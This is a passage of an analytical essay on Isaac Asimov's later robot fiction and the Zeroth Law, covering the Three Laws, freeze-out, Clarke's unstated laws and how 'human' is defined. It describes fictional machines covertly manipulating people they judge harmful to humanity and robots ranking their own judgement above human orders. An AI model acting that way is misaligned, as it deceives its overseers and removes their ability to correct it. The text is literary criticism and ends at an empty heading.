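# Isaac Asimov's later robot fiction and the Zeroth Law, 1953 to 1986

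## The novels, the stories and the Three Laws

Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) was a Russian-born American biochemist and one of the best-known science fiction writers of the twentieth century. From 1939 he wrote stories about robots with positronic brains, a fictional kind of artificial brain. Nearly all of these robots obey the Three Laws of Robotics, which rank human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival last. In his later robot fiction, from *The Caves of Steel* (1953) to *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Asimov increasingly tested these laws, until two of his robots worked out the Zeroth Law, which ranks above the First and concerns humanity as a whole.

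### The text and origin of the laws

As a teenager Asimov read many stories in which a robot turns on its maker. The pattern went back to *Frankenstein* and to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first staged in 1921, which introduced the word "robot" and ends with the robots wiping out humanity. In his introduction to *The Complete Robot* (1982), Asimov called this type "Robot-as-Menace" and said he had come to find it unbearable. He preferred the rarer stories about a lovable robot whom people mistreat, and in 1939 he set out to write one, "Robbie", about a robot nursemaid. While writing it he began to picture robots as industrial products that engineers would naturally fit with safety features. He also argued against the older stories in his 1983 introduction to *The Caves of Steel*, where he wrote that the answer to dangerous knowledge had always seemed to him to be wisdom, never ignorance.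 He pointed out that fire and speech are dangerous too, and that people would not be human without them.

Asimov and John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*, put the safeguards into words on 23 December 1940, while discussing a plot about a mind-reading robot. Each man later gave the other most of the credit, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Asimov, Isaac*. The entry also dates the laws to the mind-reading story itself, "Liar!" (1941), but that story mentions only the First Law. All three appear together for the first time in "Runaround" (1942), where an engineer ticks them off on his gloved fingers:

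1. **First Law.** A robot "may not injure a human being", and it may not, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
2. **Second Law.** A robot "must obey the orders given it by human beings", unless an order would conflict with the First Law.
3. **Third Law.** A robot "must protect its own existence", so long as doing so conflicts with neither of the other two laws.

The words "through inaction" mean that the First Law requires robots to rescue people as well as forbidding violence against them. Asimov traced the words to the Victorian poet Arthur Hugh Clough, who wrote in a satirical couplet that one must not kill but need not try too hard to keep others alive.

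The Three Laws read like a statute, and the SF Encyclopedia treats them as jurisprudence rather than science, a device for generating plots about loopholes. That description fits many of the plots, but Asimov imagined the mechanism behind the laws as something closer to physics.

### Competing potentials: the robot of "Runaround"

The robot in "Runaround" weighs an order against danger to itself. If it followed the Three Laws literally, it would look first for danger to a human being, then for an order, and would consider its own safety only if neither applied.

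Engineers Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan have come to Mercury to see whether an abandoned mining station can reopen. The photocell banks that shield them from the sun are failing, and they need selenium to repair the banks. Donovan sends Speedy, a new and very expensive robot, to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not come back. Donovan's radio fixes show him running in a rough circle around the pool, and when the men get near him he staggers and recites Gilbert and Sullivan.

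Powell works out why. Each law sets up a potential in the positronic brain, a push of a certain strength towards or away from an action. Normally the potential of an order exceeds that of self-preservation, so a robot walks into danger when someone tells it to. But the manufacturer strengthened the Third Law in Speedy's model to protect its investment, and Donovan gave his order casually, without hinting that lives depended on it. Volcanic gas near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which corrodes iron, so the danger grows as Speedy approaches. At a certain distance the strong urge to survive exactly cancels the weak order.

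Some invented numbers make the balance easier to see (Asimov gives none). Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength of 4, and the danger pushes him away with a strength of 20/r, where r is his distance from the pool. The two are equal when

4 = 20/r, so r = 5.

At a distance of 10 the push is only 2, so the order is stronger and Speedy moves inwards. At a distance of 4 the push is 5, and he backs away. He ends up at 5 from either side. The balance fixes only his distance, so he could be anywhere on the circle of radius 5. It is less clear why he keeps running instead of standing still. Powell suggests only that half the paths in Speedy's brain are out of order, which would also account for the singing.

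Speedy can no longer take new orders, so the engineers first try to raise the danger. They throw jars of oxalic acid behind him. The acid breaks down in the heat and releases more carbon monoxide. In the invented numbers, this might raise the push to 28/r and move the point of balance out to 7. Speedy retreats, but he returns to his old circle as the gas drifts off. Powell sees that changing either potential can only shift the point of balance.

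Powell therefore turns to the First Law. He walks out into sunlight that his suit can withstand for about twenty minutes, goes too far to return on his own, and calls for help. Speedy takes one step forward, halts and quotes another song. The antique robot that carried Powell there comes to his aid first, although it was built never to move without a rider, and it ignores his direct order to stop. Speedy runs in and carries him to the shade only after Powell's last, desperate call. Donovan later sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and Speedy returns in forty-two minutes.

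As the Laws are written, the Second overrides the Third, so Speedy should have walked into the gas. In Asimov's mechanism, however, the Second Law is only usually stronger than the Third. Speedy's manufacturer had cautiously strengthened his Third Law, and his order was given in a careless tone, which together made the two laws equal. The First Law is much stronger, and Powell believes it will override the other two, though he is not sure until he tries. But two demands of the First Law can still balance each other, and a robot caught between them may suffer mental freeze-out, a paralysis or permanent breakdown of the brain.

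### Could anyone build a robot without the laws?

In Asimov's *The Caves of Steel*, a detective suggests that a manufacturer that can strengthen one law might also be able to leave another out. The magazine *Galaxy* serialised the novel from October to December 1953, and Doubleday published it as a book in 1954. *Galaxy*'s editor, Horace Gold, had suggested the premise of an overcrowded world in which robots are taking human jobs, and a detective who will lose his own job if his robot partner solves the case first. Campbell had often argued that a science fiction mystery was a contradiction in terms, because the author could always invent a gadget to get the detective out of trouble. Asimov wanted to write one that did not cheat the reader. Fixed laws of robot behaviour helped greatly, because the reader could reason from them too.

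In the novel, eight billion people live on Earth in enclosed Cities, and most of them dread open country. Fifty other planets belong to the Spacers, long-lived descendants of colonists, who depend on robots and look down on Earth. Someone has murdered a Spacer roboticist at Spacetown, the Spacer settlement beside New York. The police assign the case to Elijah Baley, a plain-clothes detective who resents robots, and the Spacers supply his partner, R. Daneel Olivaw. The "R." stands for "robot", and Daneel is a humaniform robot, one that can pass for a human.

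Baley comes to suspect Daneel of the murder, and in chapter 12 he asks Dr Gerrigel, one of Earth's leading roboticists, why nobody could build a robot without the First Law. Gerrigel replies that even starting from a standard basic theory, a factory's research staff can take up to a year to make a small change to a positronic brain. That theory assumes the Three Laws, and he thinks developing a new one without them would take fifty years. He calls a brain built without the Laws "non-Asenion", Asimov's private joke about a magazine that had once misprinted his name as "Asenion".

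Baley objects that people have been making robots for thousands of years, and that somebody must have had fifty years to spare. Gerrigel replies that nobody would want to do the work, because the human race has a "Frankenstein complex", a deep fear that the creature will turn on its creator. His answer is incomplete, because he concedes that he cannot speak from his own knowledge about the Spacer worlds and says only that he would expect to have heard of such work there.

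Baley then suggests that the builders of a new humanlike brain might omit the First Law by accident, since nobody knows the theory of a lawless brain and they would not know what to avoid. Gerrigel calls this impossible and, in chapter 13, offers to test Daneel on the spot. For fifteen minutes he asks odd questions and requests odd gestures, timing the responses with a stopwatch, and then declares that Daneel has the First Law. Baley objects that a doctor who had never heard of Braille might take a blind man's reading as proof of sight. Gerrigel answers that he had tested the eyes, so to speak, and not the reading. He adds that a robot's brain is completely analysable, or no one could have built it, so a robot cannot fake its responses.

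This clears Daneel, but it does not show that every possible brain must contain the laws. Gerrigel's main claim is best read as an estimate of what it would cost to build a brain without them, combined with a guess about what people would be willing to pay for.

The engineers in the earlier stories had much more freedom to change the Laws. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the manufacturer has built several robots without the First Law's clause against allowing humans to come to harm through inaction. It did so because ordinary robots kept rushing into weak radiation to rescue people who were in no real danger, and were destroyed. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, is appalled by the change. She argues that a modified robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to.

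One can reconcile Calvin's robots with Gerrigel's theory. Calvin's story takes place in the twenty-first century, when there was far less accumulated design work to redo. Adjusting a law is also a smaller job than removing all three, and Gerrigel never estimates the work needed to cut one law in half. By Baley's time, however, the laws are the foundation of the brain, and the later plots depend less on editing them than on what a robot counts as "harm" or as a "human being".

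### The later works, and the decision to join two series

*The Naked Sun*, which *Astounding* serialised in late 1956 and Doubleday published in 1957, sends Baley and Daneel to Solaria, a Spacer world with few people and a vast number of robots. Solarians can hardly bear to meet in person, yet someone has killed one of them at close quarters. The suspect is his widow, Gladia Delmarre, who returns in the later novels.

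Doubleday wanted a third book. In July 1958 Asimov began one, titled *The Bounds of Infinity*, but gave up after four chapters, feeling that he could handle neither the love story nor an even balance of humans and robots. Twenty-five years passed before he finished another robot novel. He had grown more interested in explaining science, and he blamed the Soviet satellite Sputnik for spoiling science fiction for him, though the SF Encyclopedia suggests that some personal crisis may also have played a part. He never stopped writing fiction. In his 1982 essay *The Story Behind the "Foundation"*, Asimov counted three novels and well over a hundred short stories from the 1960s and 1970s, but said that about four-fifths of his output was non-fiction.

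Two of the most important robot stories come from this period, and neither involves Baley or Daneel. In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), the manufacturer asks two advanced robots how people on Earth might come to accept robots, which leads them to consider which human beings a robot should obey. "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), which won the Hugo and Nebula awards, follows a household robot named Andrew Martin through a two-hundred-year effort to be recognized as a man.

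Asimov's other famous series, Foundation, brought him back to novels. The Foundation stories, which he began in 1941, concern the fall of a Galactic Empire and a plan to shorten the dark age that follows using psychohistory, a fictional science that predicts the behaviour of very large populations. Readers had been asking for a continuation for decades. In January 1981, by Asimov's account, a senior editor at Doubleday told him that he was going to write a novel and would get an advance of $50,000. Asimov, whose average advance was about $3,000, protested that this was far too much. The resulting novel, *Foundation's Edge* (1982), spent twenty-five weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list, and Doubleday promptly signed him up for more.

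He returned to Baley first, in *The Robots of Dawn* (1983). The detective travels to Aurora, the leading Spacer world, to find out who put a humaniform robot into mental freeze-out. There he meets R. Giskard Reventlov, a plain-looking metal robot who can secretly sense and adjust human minds. *Robots and Empire* (1985) takes place about two centuries later. Baley is long dead, and a new wave of colonists from Earth, the Settlers, is spreading through the galaxy without robots. Daneel and Giskard, who now belong to Gladia, discover a Spacer plot against Earth and try to stop it.

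Two more works followed in 1986. In the short story "Robot Dreams", Susan Calvin questions an experimental robot that has begun to dream. In its dream, a robot's only law is to protect itself. *Foundation and Earth* is set in the far future of the Foundation series. Its hero, Golan Trevize, has chosen Gaia, a planet with one shared mind, as the model for the whole galaxy, and he searches for the forgotten Earth to learn why he was right.

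By then Asimov had decided to make the robot novels and the Foundation novels parts of a single history. In his memoir *I. Asimov* (1994) he recalled that two old friends, Lester and Judy-Lynn del Rey, the editors of Del Rey Books, advised against it because they thought readers would prefer the two worlds kept apart. His editors at Doubleday encouraged the merger, which he privately wanted anyway. Doubleday later used it as a selling point, advertising *Robots and Empire* on its jacket, reproduced on the web page *Hacker Perspective*, as a book that interweaves the Robot, Foundation and Empire series.

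The obvious difficulty with the plan was that the Galactic Empire has no robots. Asimov had to explain where they went, and his explanation gave Daneel and Giskard a hidden part in human history. He had none of this in mind when he wrote the first two Baley novels. The SF Encyclopedia observes that in 1958 both series looked finished and nobody had any reason to think them related. Passages in *The Caves of Steel* that seem to anticipate the Zeroth Law are poor evidence of an early plan, since Asimov settled on the plan some thirty years later.

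## How robots settle conflicts between the laws

In "Runaround", Speedy has to choose between an order and his own safety. Other robots in Asimov's fiction face choices in which a person will be harmed whatever they do. The wording of the First Law doesn't resolve these conflicts, because a robot that can save one person only by hurting another breaks the law whether or not it acts.

Asimov's robots settle these conflicts by estimating harm. In "Robbie", the nursemaid robot snatches a little girl named Gloria out of the path of a tractor without slowing down, and knocks the breath out of her. Strictly speaking, he has injured a human being. Clarke's two-part study in the magazine *IEEE Computer*, *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), uses the scene to argue that a robot must be able to judge how far it may breach the laws. Often it cannot act without some risk to somebody.

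### Comparing harms

*The Robots of Dawn* contains the most detailed account of this judgement, because Baley has to learn how a robot's mind can fail. Han Fastolfe, Aurora's leading roboticist, explains that all but the simplest modern robots work out which course of action would cause less misery, and take it. When two courses seem about equally harmful, a robot generally gives more weight to harm it would cause by acting than to harm it would merely allow. If the truth would hurt about as much as a lie, the robot tells the truth.

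Invented numbers show what the rule about action does. Suppose a robot counts any harm it would cause itself at one and a half times its real size. A man is about to suffer an injury of size 10, and the robot can prevent it only by shoving a bystander, who would suffer an injury of size h. The robot shoves the bystander if

1.5 × h < 10, which means h < 6.7.

If the bystander's injury would be 8, the robot lets the man suffer 10, although shoving would have caused less total harm. If the bystander risks only a bruise of size 1, the extra weight does not change the robot's decision. This fits the novel's qualification that the rule holds only when other things are "reasonably equal".

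When many people are in danger, robots decide by counting them. A character in "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" explains that a robot trying to judge people's talent or usefulness to society would take so long that it could hardly act, "so we go by numbers". Clarke points out that the stories are inconsistent on this. In *The Naked Sun*, for instance, a robot tells a human that it must put his safety before another person's.

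When a robot concludes that it cannot help a human, it stops weighing the First Law against the other laws. In "Little Lost Robot", Susan Calvin drops a weight towards a man in front of a row of robots. The robots stay seated because they believe that electric cables between them and the man would kill them before they reached him. One of them explains that its death would have saved nobody, and that by surviving it might protect another human later. The modified robot that Calvin is hunting had given the others this argument to hide that it would not have moved anyway.

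The relative strength of the laws also differs between worlds. In *The Robots of Dawn*, robots on the Spacer worlds normally have a strengthened Third Law like Speedy's. It still ranks below the Second, but by a smaller margin than on Earth. A Spacer robot would question an order to destroy itself, and would carry it out only for a legitimate reason, such as "a clear and present danger".

### Delay and discomfort

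A robot needs time to compare closely matched options. One character in *The Robots of Dawn* warns against thinking of a robot's response as a simple yes or no, because its speed matters too. In *Robots and Empire*, an ordinary robot reacts more slowly to a humaniform robot because it cannot quickly tell whether it is facing a human being. The laws contain no rule for how long a robot should deliberate. If it stops to gather more facts, it may find a better rescue or notice somebody in worse danger, but it may also arrive too late.

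In *The Naked Sun*, Daneel tells Baley that an action which satisfies one law but goes against another overloads circuits in a robot's brain, and he compares the effect to human pain. His example is a forceful order to let a human do the robot's work. Robots on Solaria are so specialised that this work may be a robot's only purpose.

Which laws conflict here is unclear, because a robot that steps aside is obeying the Second Law. The robot may also be under an older order to do the job, or it may think the work will harm the human. Or it may have a drive to do its job that is not part of the Three Laws.

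In *Robots and Empire*, Daneel finds it very unpleasant when a decision takes too long by a robot's standards. He can only come close to imagining life without the laws by thinking of that feeling as permanent.

### Mental freeze-out and the puzzle of Jander

Herbie, the mind-reading robot in "Liar!", is the first robot to break down completely over a dilemma. He counts hurt feelings as harm, so he tells people whatever they want to hear. He lets Calvin believe that a colleague loves her, and she finds out that it is untrue. Two other colleagues want Herbie to tell them what manufacturing error made him telepathic. Answering would wound their pride, because a machine would have solved a problem that they could not, but keeping quiet would deny them an answer they badly want. Calvin repeats both halves of the dilemma to him until he screams and collapses for good.

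Contradictory orders can have a similar effect. In the first chapter of *The Robots of Dawn*, a messenger robot on Earth falters between two such orders of roughly equal strength. Roboticists call this "an equipotential of contradiction on the second level", meaning the level of the Second Law, but most people call it roblock.

By Baley's time, better robots have a safeguard. Fastolfe thinks a modern robot is unlikely ever to find two courses exactly equally harmful. If it did, it would pick one at random and follow it without question. If Herbie had been built this way, he would have spoken or kept silent, and somebody would have felt hurt, but he would have survived.

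The second half of the rule, following the choice without question, matters as much as choosing at random. Clarke suggests that a deadlocked robot might instead make a small arbitrary change, such as moving a short distance in any direction, and then think again. That would not have freed Speedy, because a small step either way would only have led him back to his circle. He needed to commit to either fetching the selenium or giving up. A coin toss would have ended the circling, but half the time it would have left the two engineers without the selenium they needed to stay alive.

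The safeguard makes the central crime of *The Robots of Dawn* hard to explain. Jander Panell, a humaniform robot almost identical to Daneel, has gone into mental freeze-out, and nobody can revive him. Two carelessly given, conflicting orders should not have caused this, since his brain would have chosen between them. It is also unlikely that somebody simply told him to destroy himself, because a Spacer robot would have questioned the order.

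Jander had joined Gladia's household, and she thought of him as a husband. Baley also considers whether this relationship might have created an impossible conflict of feeling, but Fastolfe rejects this idea too. He says an ordinary emotional contradiction could not get past the random choice without very careful adjustment under very unusual conditions.

Sabotage remains possible. People on Aurora regard it as mathematically certain that every robot brain, however intricate, can be jammed by some contradiction. According to Fastolfe, an expert could jam a brain like Jander's only by leading it through a long and skilful series of questions and orders, and would need to know the theory behind its design. Fastolfe, who designed Jander, has shared that theory with nobody. He insists that only he could have done it and that he did not. He suggests only a chance failure in the brain, which is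 possible but sounds like an excuse. Baley therefore has to explain the breakdown of a robot whose design seems to rule out any other innocent cause.

### Harm without conflict

In all these cases the robot knows about the harm and cannot avoid it. A robot that does not know faces no conflict between the laws, and it can help kill someone without hesitating. Asimov used this idea in the solutions to his first two robot mysteries.

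In *The Caves of Steel*, a killer from New York could not have taken a weapon through the guarded entrance to Spacetown, and few City people could bear to walk there across open country. A robot could easily make the walk, but the First Law would stop it from committing murder. In chapter 18 Baley shows that the crime required both a human and a robot. His superior, Police Commissioner Julius Enderby, told an office robot, R. Sammy, to carry a blaster across the open ground. Enderby entered Spacetown in the usual way, took the blaster from R. Sammy, fired it and handed it back. Carrying a weapon does not in itself break the First Law. Early in the novel, the robot Daneel points a blaster at a hostile crowd, although he could never have shot anyone.

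Commissioner Enderby meant to destroy Daneel, a robot that the roboticist Roj Sarton had built to look like himself. Enderby had broken his glasses, mistook Sarton for Daneel and killed him. R. Sammy intended no harm, and even a full explanation of the plan would not have warned him that a man was going to die.

*The Naked Sun* takes the method further by dividing a crime between several robots. Hannis Gruer, Solaria's head of security, drinks poison during a video call with Baley, who can only shout for Gruer's robots to help. In the simplest form of the trick, as Clarke describes it, someone tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve the milk. The first robot does not know that anyone will drink it, and the second does not know about the chemical.

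The robots could discover the plot by comparing their actions. This would be technically easy, because Solaria's robots are in contact with one another across the planet. But the First Law gives them no reason to do it unless they already suspect something. The same network also means that the poisoner could have been anywhere on Solaria.

Baley concludes that roboticists have been misquoting the First Law by leaving out essential words. He argues that, properly stated, it forbids a robot to do anything that "to its knowledge" would harm a human being, or "knowingly" to allow harm through inaction. Under this wording, a robot can still harm people if it does not know that its actions will do so.

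"Lenny" (1958) shows the difference between causing harm and being to blame for it. A robot with a childlike mind brushes aside a man's threatening arm and breaks it. The story defends the robot on the grounds that it could not have known the bone would break and so deserves no moral blame, which may well be right.

The murder that first brings Baley to Solaria depends on a robot's ignorance. The roboticist Jothan Leebig has instructed a household robot to detach its arm and hand it to Gladia during a quarrel with her husband, and she kills him with it. The First Law does not stop the robot from handing over the arm, because the robot does not know what the arm is for. When it sees the result, the knowledge that it has let a human being come to harm ruins its brain.

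Leebig also has a much larger project, a spaceship run by its own positronic brain. Such a ship would need no crew, and so no air, food or living quarters, and it could carry heavier weapons than a crewed warship and respond faster. Baley realizes that a ship that has never carried people could assume that other ships carry none either. It would then fire on them and kill everyone on board without any First Law conflict. Asimov's later novels also include robots whose makers have given them too narrow a definition of "human", but the warship may define humans correctly and still fail to recognize that they are aboard other ships.

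The early story "Reason" (1941) is hard to reconcile with Baley's argument. In it, a robot in charge of a space station that beams energy to Earth refuses to believe that Earth exists. By Baley's logic, the First Law should give it no reason to protect people there. Yet it holds the beam steady through a dangerous storm, and keeps the human engineers out of the control room because it can do the job better than they can. One of the engineers attributes this to the First Law, suggesting that the law could work beneath the robot's conscious beliefs. The most likely explanation is that Asimov wrote the story before he had worked out the Three Laws, and added them when he revised it for the collection *I, Robot* (1950).

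A person could also cause this kind of ignorance with an order. In "Robot Dreams", Calvin's colleague tells the experimental robot not to move, speak or hear until she says its name again. Clarke notes that Asimov seems never to have asked whether the laws still work in a robot that is waiting. If they do not, a burglar could tell a robot guard to wait, and it would then ignore an attack on the people it was guarding.

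### Clarke's unstated laws

Clarke, an information technology consultant, asked what a designer would have to build for robots to behave as Asimov's do. He found that the written laws were not enough and worked out several more that the stories seem to take for granted.

| Unstated law | Rank | Why Clarke thinks it necessary |
|---|---|---|
| A robot may act only while the laws govern its actions. | Above all the others | In "Robbie", a robot would stop working long before its First Law could fail. |
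| A robot must obey the robots set over it. | Between the Second and Third Laws | Several stories put one robot in charge of others. |
| A robot must protect the robots set over it. | Below obedience, above its own survival | A group of robots may depend on its overseer. |
| A robot must do the job it was built for. | Below the other laws of conduct | In "Feminine Intuition" (1969), robots have brain pathways designed for specific tasks. |
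| A robot may not help to make a robot that is free of the laws. | Clarke gives none | Robots will eventually design and build other robots. |

Some of these additions are easier to do without than others. A human could order a group of robots to obey an overseer, and the Second Law would then cover the arrangement. Clarke considered this but thought it would cause trouble, for example over how far the order extended. The ban on making lawless robots looks less necessary in Baley's time, when Dr Gerrigel believes nobody could build such a brain without decades of new theory. The law about doing one's job is the most convincing, because it also explains why Daneel's Solarian robots suffer when a human takes over their work. Even the longer list does not deal with ignorance, since the two robots with the glass of milk could obey every law on it.

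Clarke concluded that Asimov's stories, taken together, disprove the idea they started from, and that it is "not possible to reliably constrain the behavior of robots" with a set of rules. This probably overstates what Asimov set out to show. Asimov first thought of the laws as a safety feature, which can be worth having even if it sometimes fails. He also needed the laws to fail so that he could write about the results. In *The Rest of the Robots* (1964) he wrote that they had "just enough ambiguity" to supply the conflicts for new stories, and that he was relieved he could always find another angle. Because he chose stories in which robots malfunction, they cannot show how often robots would malfunction under the laws.

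Asimov's stories can still show that a rule has a gap, and one good example is enough. Mental freeze-out is a weaker example because it depends on an imaginary brain with imaginary potentials, and Asimov could repair it by giving later robots a random choice. The divided poisoning is the strongest part of Clarke's case because it requires only two helpers, neither of whom knows what the other has done, and would work just as well with human servants.

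Better judgement might narrow that gap as well. A robot as shrewd as Daneel might wonder why anyone wanted a strange chemical in a glass of milk, and ask who was going to drink it. The warship would be much less likely to catch its mistake, because its builders could also control what it learned about other ships.

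## From the meaning of "human" to the Zeroth Law

The crewless warship in *The Naked Sun* would kill people because it did not know they were there. A robot can also kill someone it knows is there if its makers gave it a definition of "human being" that excludes that person. The Three Laws require robots to protect and obey human beings but do not define the term. Clarke points out that a designer could build in a definition based, for instance, on skin colour, height or accent, and so change what a robot does without changing the wording of its laws.

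### The Georges decide whom to obey

Asimov meant "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974) as an ultimate test of the Three Laws. U.S. Robots, the manufacturer in the Susan Calvin stories, has so far used its robots in space, where they work among trained scientists and engineers. On Earth they would meet all kinds of people, and one character asks whether a robot should have to obey children, fools and criminals, or even a well-meaning and clever man who knows too little to foresee what his order will do.

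The company's director of research builds a series of robots, the Georges, to work on the problem. A George starts by obeying every order and is supposed to learn which people deserve obedience. The director explains to George Ten that the laws mention human beings without elaboration, and quotes the psalm that gives the story its title: "What is man, that thou art mindful of him?" George Ten says he can get no further unless he talks to George Nine. Together they advise the company to first build robot birds and insects to correct ecological problems. These robots would be too simple to need the Three Laws and would get people used to robots.

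The company then puts both Georges into storage, but now and then they have just enough power to exchange a few words about the director's question. They agree that a robot should obey a human being who is "fit by mind, character, and knowledge" to give the order, and that they should ignore shape and form when they compare human beings. George Ten and George Nine are better educated and more rational than anyone they have met, and they differ from people only in their bodies. Each therefore concludes that the other is a human being, and one "more fit than the others".

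If the Georges are making a mistake, it is in how they use the rule about shape and form. The rule is sensible for choosing between two people, because it stops a robot from preferring the taller or the paler one. But the Georges also use it to decide who counts as a person, and a test that ignores bodies cannot exclude a robot. The director could have told them that only members of the human species count, but he asked them to work out for themselves which differences matter. The Three Laws are unchanged, yet under the Georges' reading a robot should put a George's orders ahead of its maker's.

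### Andrew Martin becomes a man

"The Bicentennial Man" (1976) approaches the same boundary more sympathetically. Its hero, Andrew Martin, has won his legal freedom and started wearing clothes when two youths stop him on his way to a library. They point out that nobody owns him and talk of taking him apart or ordering him to do it himself. Andrew can neither refuse a firm order nor fight them off. George, the grandson of his first owner, arrives and threatens to set Andrew on them, and they run away.

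The threat is a bluff, since the First Law would stop Andrew from hurting them. Blum, in *Robots, Slaves, and the Paradox of the Human Condition* (2016), calls this a psychological rather than a technical use of the laws. Legal freedom has not helped Andrew, because the Second Law makes him obey any human being, whether or not he has an owner. George's family later campaigns against the "fearsome power" that every human has over every robot, and wins a legal ban on orders that would harm a robot. The ban restrains only people, so a robot given an illegal order would presumably still have to obey it.

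Andrew then sets out to become human. He moves into an android body and designs artificial organs, which people begin to use too. His lawyers bring one case after another to broaden the legal meaning of "human". For Clarke, the story's central point is that as people replace more of their bodies with devices, it gets harder to say why a robot with a similar body should not count as human. Legislators still hesitate because Andrew cannot die.

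Andrew therefore asks a robot surgeon to alter his positronic brain so that it will slowly decay. The surgeon refuses, because the operation would harm a human being. Andrew replies that he is a robot too, so the First Law does not apply, and then orders the surgeon to operate. Strictly, the Second Law does not require a robot to obey another robot, but the surgeon obeys because Andrew gives the order firmly and looks so much like a man. The surgeon thus treats him as a robot under the First Law and as almost human under the Second. If it had accepted him as fully human, it could not have performed the operation that persuaded the World Legislature to declare him a man.

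Andrew denies that choosing to die breaks the Third Law, though it plainly seems to. He says he had to choose between the death of his body and the death of his aspirations and desires, and that keeping his body alive by accepting "the greater death" would have broken the law. Blum describes Andrew as able to choose between himself and himself.

The argument works only if the "existence" that the law protects includes a robot's hopes, and Andrew supplies that meaning himself. He also weakens his case by adding that death will be worth it even if it does not make him human, because it will at least end his striving. He would then lose both his body and the aspiration he was dying to protect. His defence is stronger if he believes the operation will probably succeed and nothing else will. Clarke suggests that a designer could rule out such reasoning by rewriting the Third Law to forbid self-inflicted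 harm explicitly.

A robot in Asimov's "Robot Dreams" (1986) makes a similar claim while describing a dream. Elvex, which is ten days old and has an experimental brain based on fractal geometry, dreams of weary, overworked robots whose only law is to protect their own existence. Susan Calvin concludes that robots may have an unconscious layer of thought outside the control of the laws. She has an electron gun ready but does not fire when she hears this. She destroys Elvex only after she asks about a man in the dream who said "Let my people go!" and it replies, "I was the man." Asimov Reviews takes the meaning of "human being" to be one of the story's main questions, and the timing of the shot supports that reading.

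### The accent test on Solaria

The Georges, Andrew and Elvex all extend the word "human" to include robots. In *Robots and Empire*, the people of Solaria have narrowed its meaning. They have disappeared from their planet, leaving millions of robots behind, and several Settler ships have been destroyed after landing there. D.G. Baley, a Settler captain descended from the detective, goes to investigate and takes Gladia with him because she was born on Solaria.

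The overseer of an estate, a humaniform robot who looks like a woman, attacks D.G. as soon as he questions her. Solarian robots recognise people as human only if they speak with a Solarian accent. According to the plot summary in Fandom's *Robots and Empire*, the overseer accepts that Gladia is human, but this does not override her instructions to destroy intruders. She then overpowers Daneel as he tries to hold her off.

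Baley's amended First Law, with its words "to its knowledge", would not help here. The overseer can see D.G., hear him speak and know that a blow will kill him, but it decides who is human by accent, so more facts about him would not change its judgment.

### Earlier hints of a higher law

Asimov had described machines that serve humanity as a whole long before *Robots and Empire*. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), set in 2052, four giant computers called the Machines manage the world economy. They have begun to make small errors, and the losses fall on people connected with the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, suspects that the Society is sabotaging the Machines by ignoring their instructions.

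Calvin thinks the errors are deliberate. The Machines have worked out that humanity needs them, so they are moving their opponents out of positions of influence. They keep this secret because people would resent it. In her view they have generalised the First Law, so that no machine may harm humanity or, through inaction, let it come to harm.

That is almost exactly the Zeroth Law, thirty-five years early. But Calvin presents it as an interpretation of the First Law, which remains the highest law. The Machines may harm a person only minimally, and then only "to save a greater number". Their victims suffer career setbacks. Asimov never addresses in the story whether a Machine could kill somebody for humanity's sake.

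The other precursor comes near the climax of *The Caves of Steel*, when Baley reflects bitterly that a robot must not hurt a human being unless it can find a way to prove that the harm is "for the human being's ultimate good after all". Baley is complaining about paternalism and means the good of the person who gets hurt, though readers who know the later novels may hear the Zeroth Law in his words. Jacques Brécard's 1956 French translation came closer to the Zeroth Law than Asimov's original by changing the sentence so that the harm had to benefit humanity in general.

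### How Daneel reaches the Zeroth Law

In *Robots and Empire*, Daneel starts from what the dying Baley told him. Fandomania's *The Fourth Robot Novel* quotes the speech. Baley says that no individual death is important, because people leave their work behind, and each person's work becomes part of a totality that lasts as long as humanity does. He compares this totality of lives, "past and present and to come", to a tapestry that has been growing for tens of thousands of years. Each life is "one thread in the tapestry", and he tells Daneel to keep his mind on the tapestry and not let the end of a single thread affect him.

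Baley's speech is at first a kindness, meant to help Daneel bear a human being's death. A robot that watches a human being die may suffer badly even if it could not have prevented the death. Daneel remembers the words for well over a century before he bases a law on them.

The robots on Solaria give Daneel and Giskard a second idea. If a designer can decide who counts as human, even the First Law may not be absolute, and the laws may be "whatever those who design robots define them to be". Daneel and Giskard reject narrow definitions, which they expect to lead to "measureless destruction", and settle on "all members of the species, Homo sapiens". This is hard to reconcile with Clarke's view that Asimov's robots end up defining "human" and "humanity" to include themselves, and ultimately themselves alone. The Georges certainly begin to do this, but Daneel and Giskard choose a biological definition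 under which neither of them is human.

They next suppose that if human beings can modify the laws, perhaps robots could too, under the right conditions. The speaker breaks off at "we ourselves might mod" because the idea has brought the speaker close to mental freeze-out. A robot apparently has little trouble discussing what engineers have done to other robots' laws, but it can hardly speak of changing its own.

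The robots also have a practical reason to continue. One of them senses an approaching catastrophe but says it can only follow the laws. The First Law requires them to protect whoever is in front of them, including people who may be plotting against Earth.

Daneel finally states the new law to Vasilia Aliena, a roboticist and the estranged daughter of Han Fastolfe. The *Isaac Asimov FAQ, Part 3/4* places the moment in chapter 63. "Humanity as a whole is more important than a single human being," he tells her, and there is a law greater than the First. The others have to change to make room for it, so that the revised set reads:

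0. **Zeroth Law.** A robot "may not injure humanity" and may not, "through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm".
1. **First Law.** A robot may not injure a human being, or allow one to come to harm through inaction, "unless this would violate the Zeroth Law".
2. **Second Law.** A robot must obey human beings, unless an order would conflict with the Zeroth or First Law.
3. **Third Law.** A robot must protect its own existence, so long as this does not conflict with the Zeroth, First or Second Law.

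The most important change is the "unless" in the First Law. The original wording had no exceptions, but now a robot may kill somebody if humanity's safety requires it. The FAQ notes that the Zeroth Law is not part of the engineering of positronic brains and that only a very sophisticated robot could even accept it. The First Law has a strong potential built in at the factory, while Daneel's law has only the force of his own conviction, so ranking it first does not guarantee that it will override the First Law in his brain.

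### Does the First Law imply the Zeroth?

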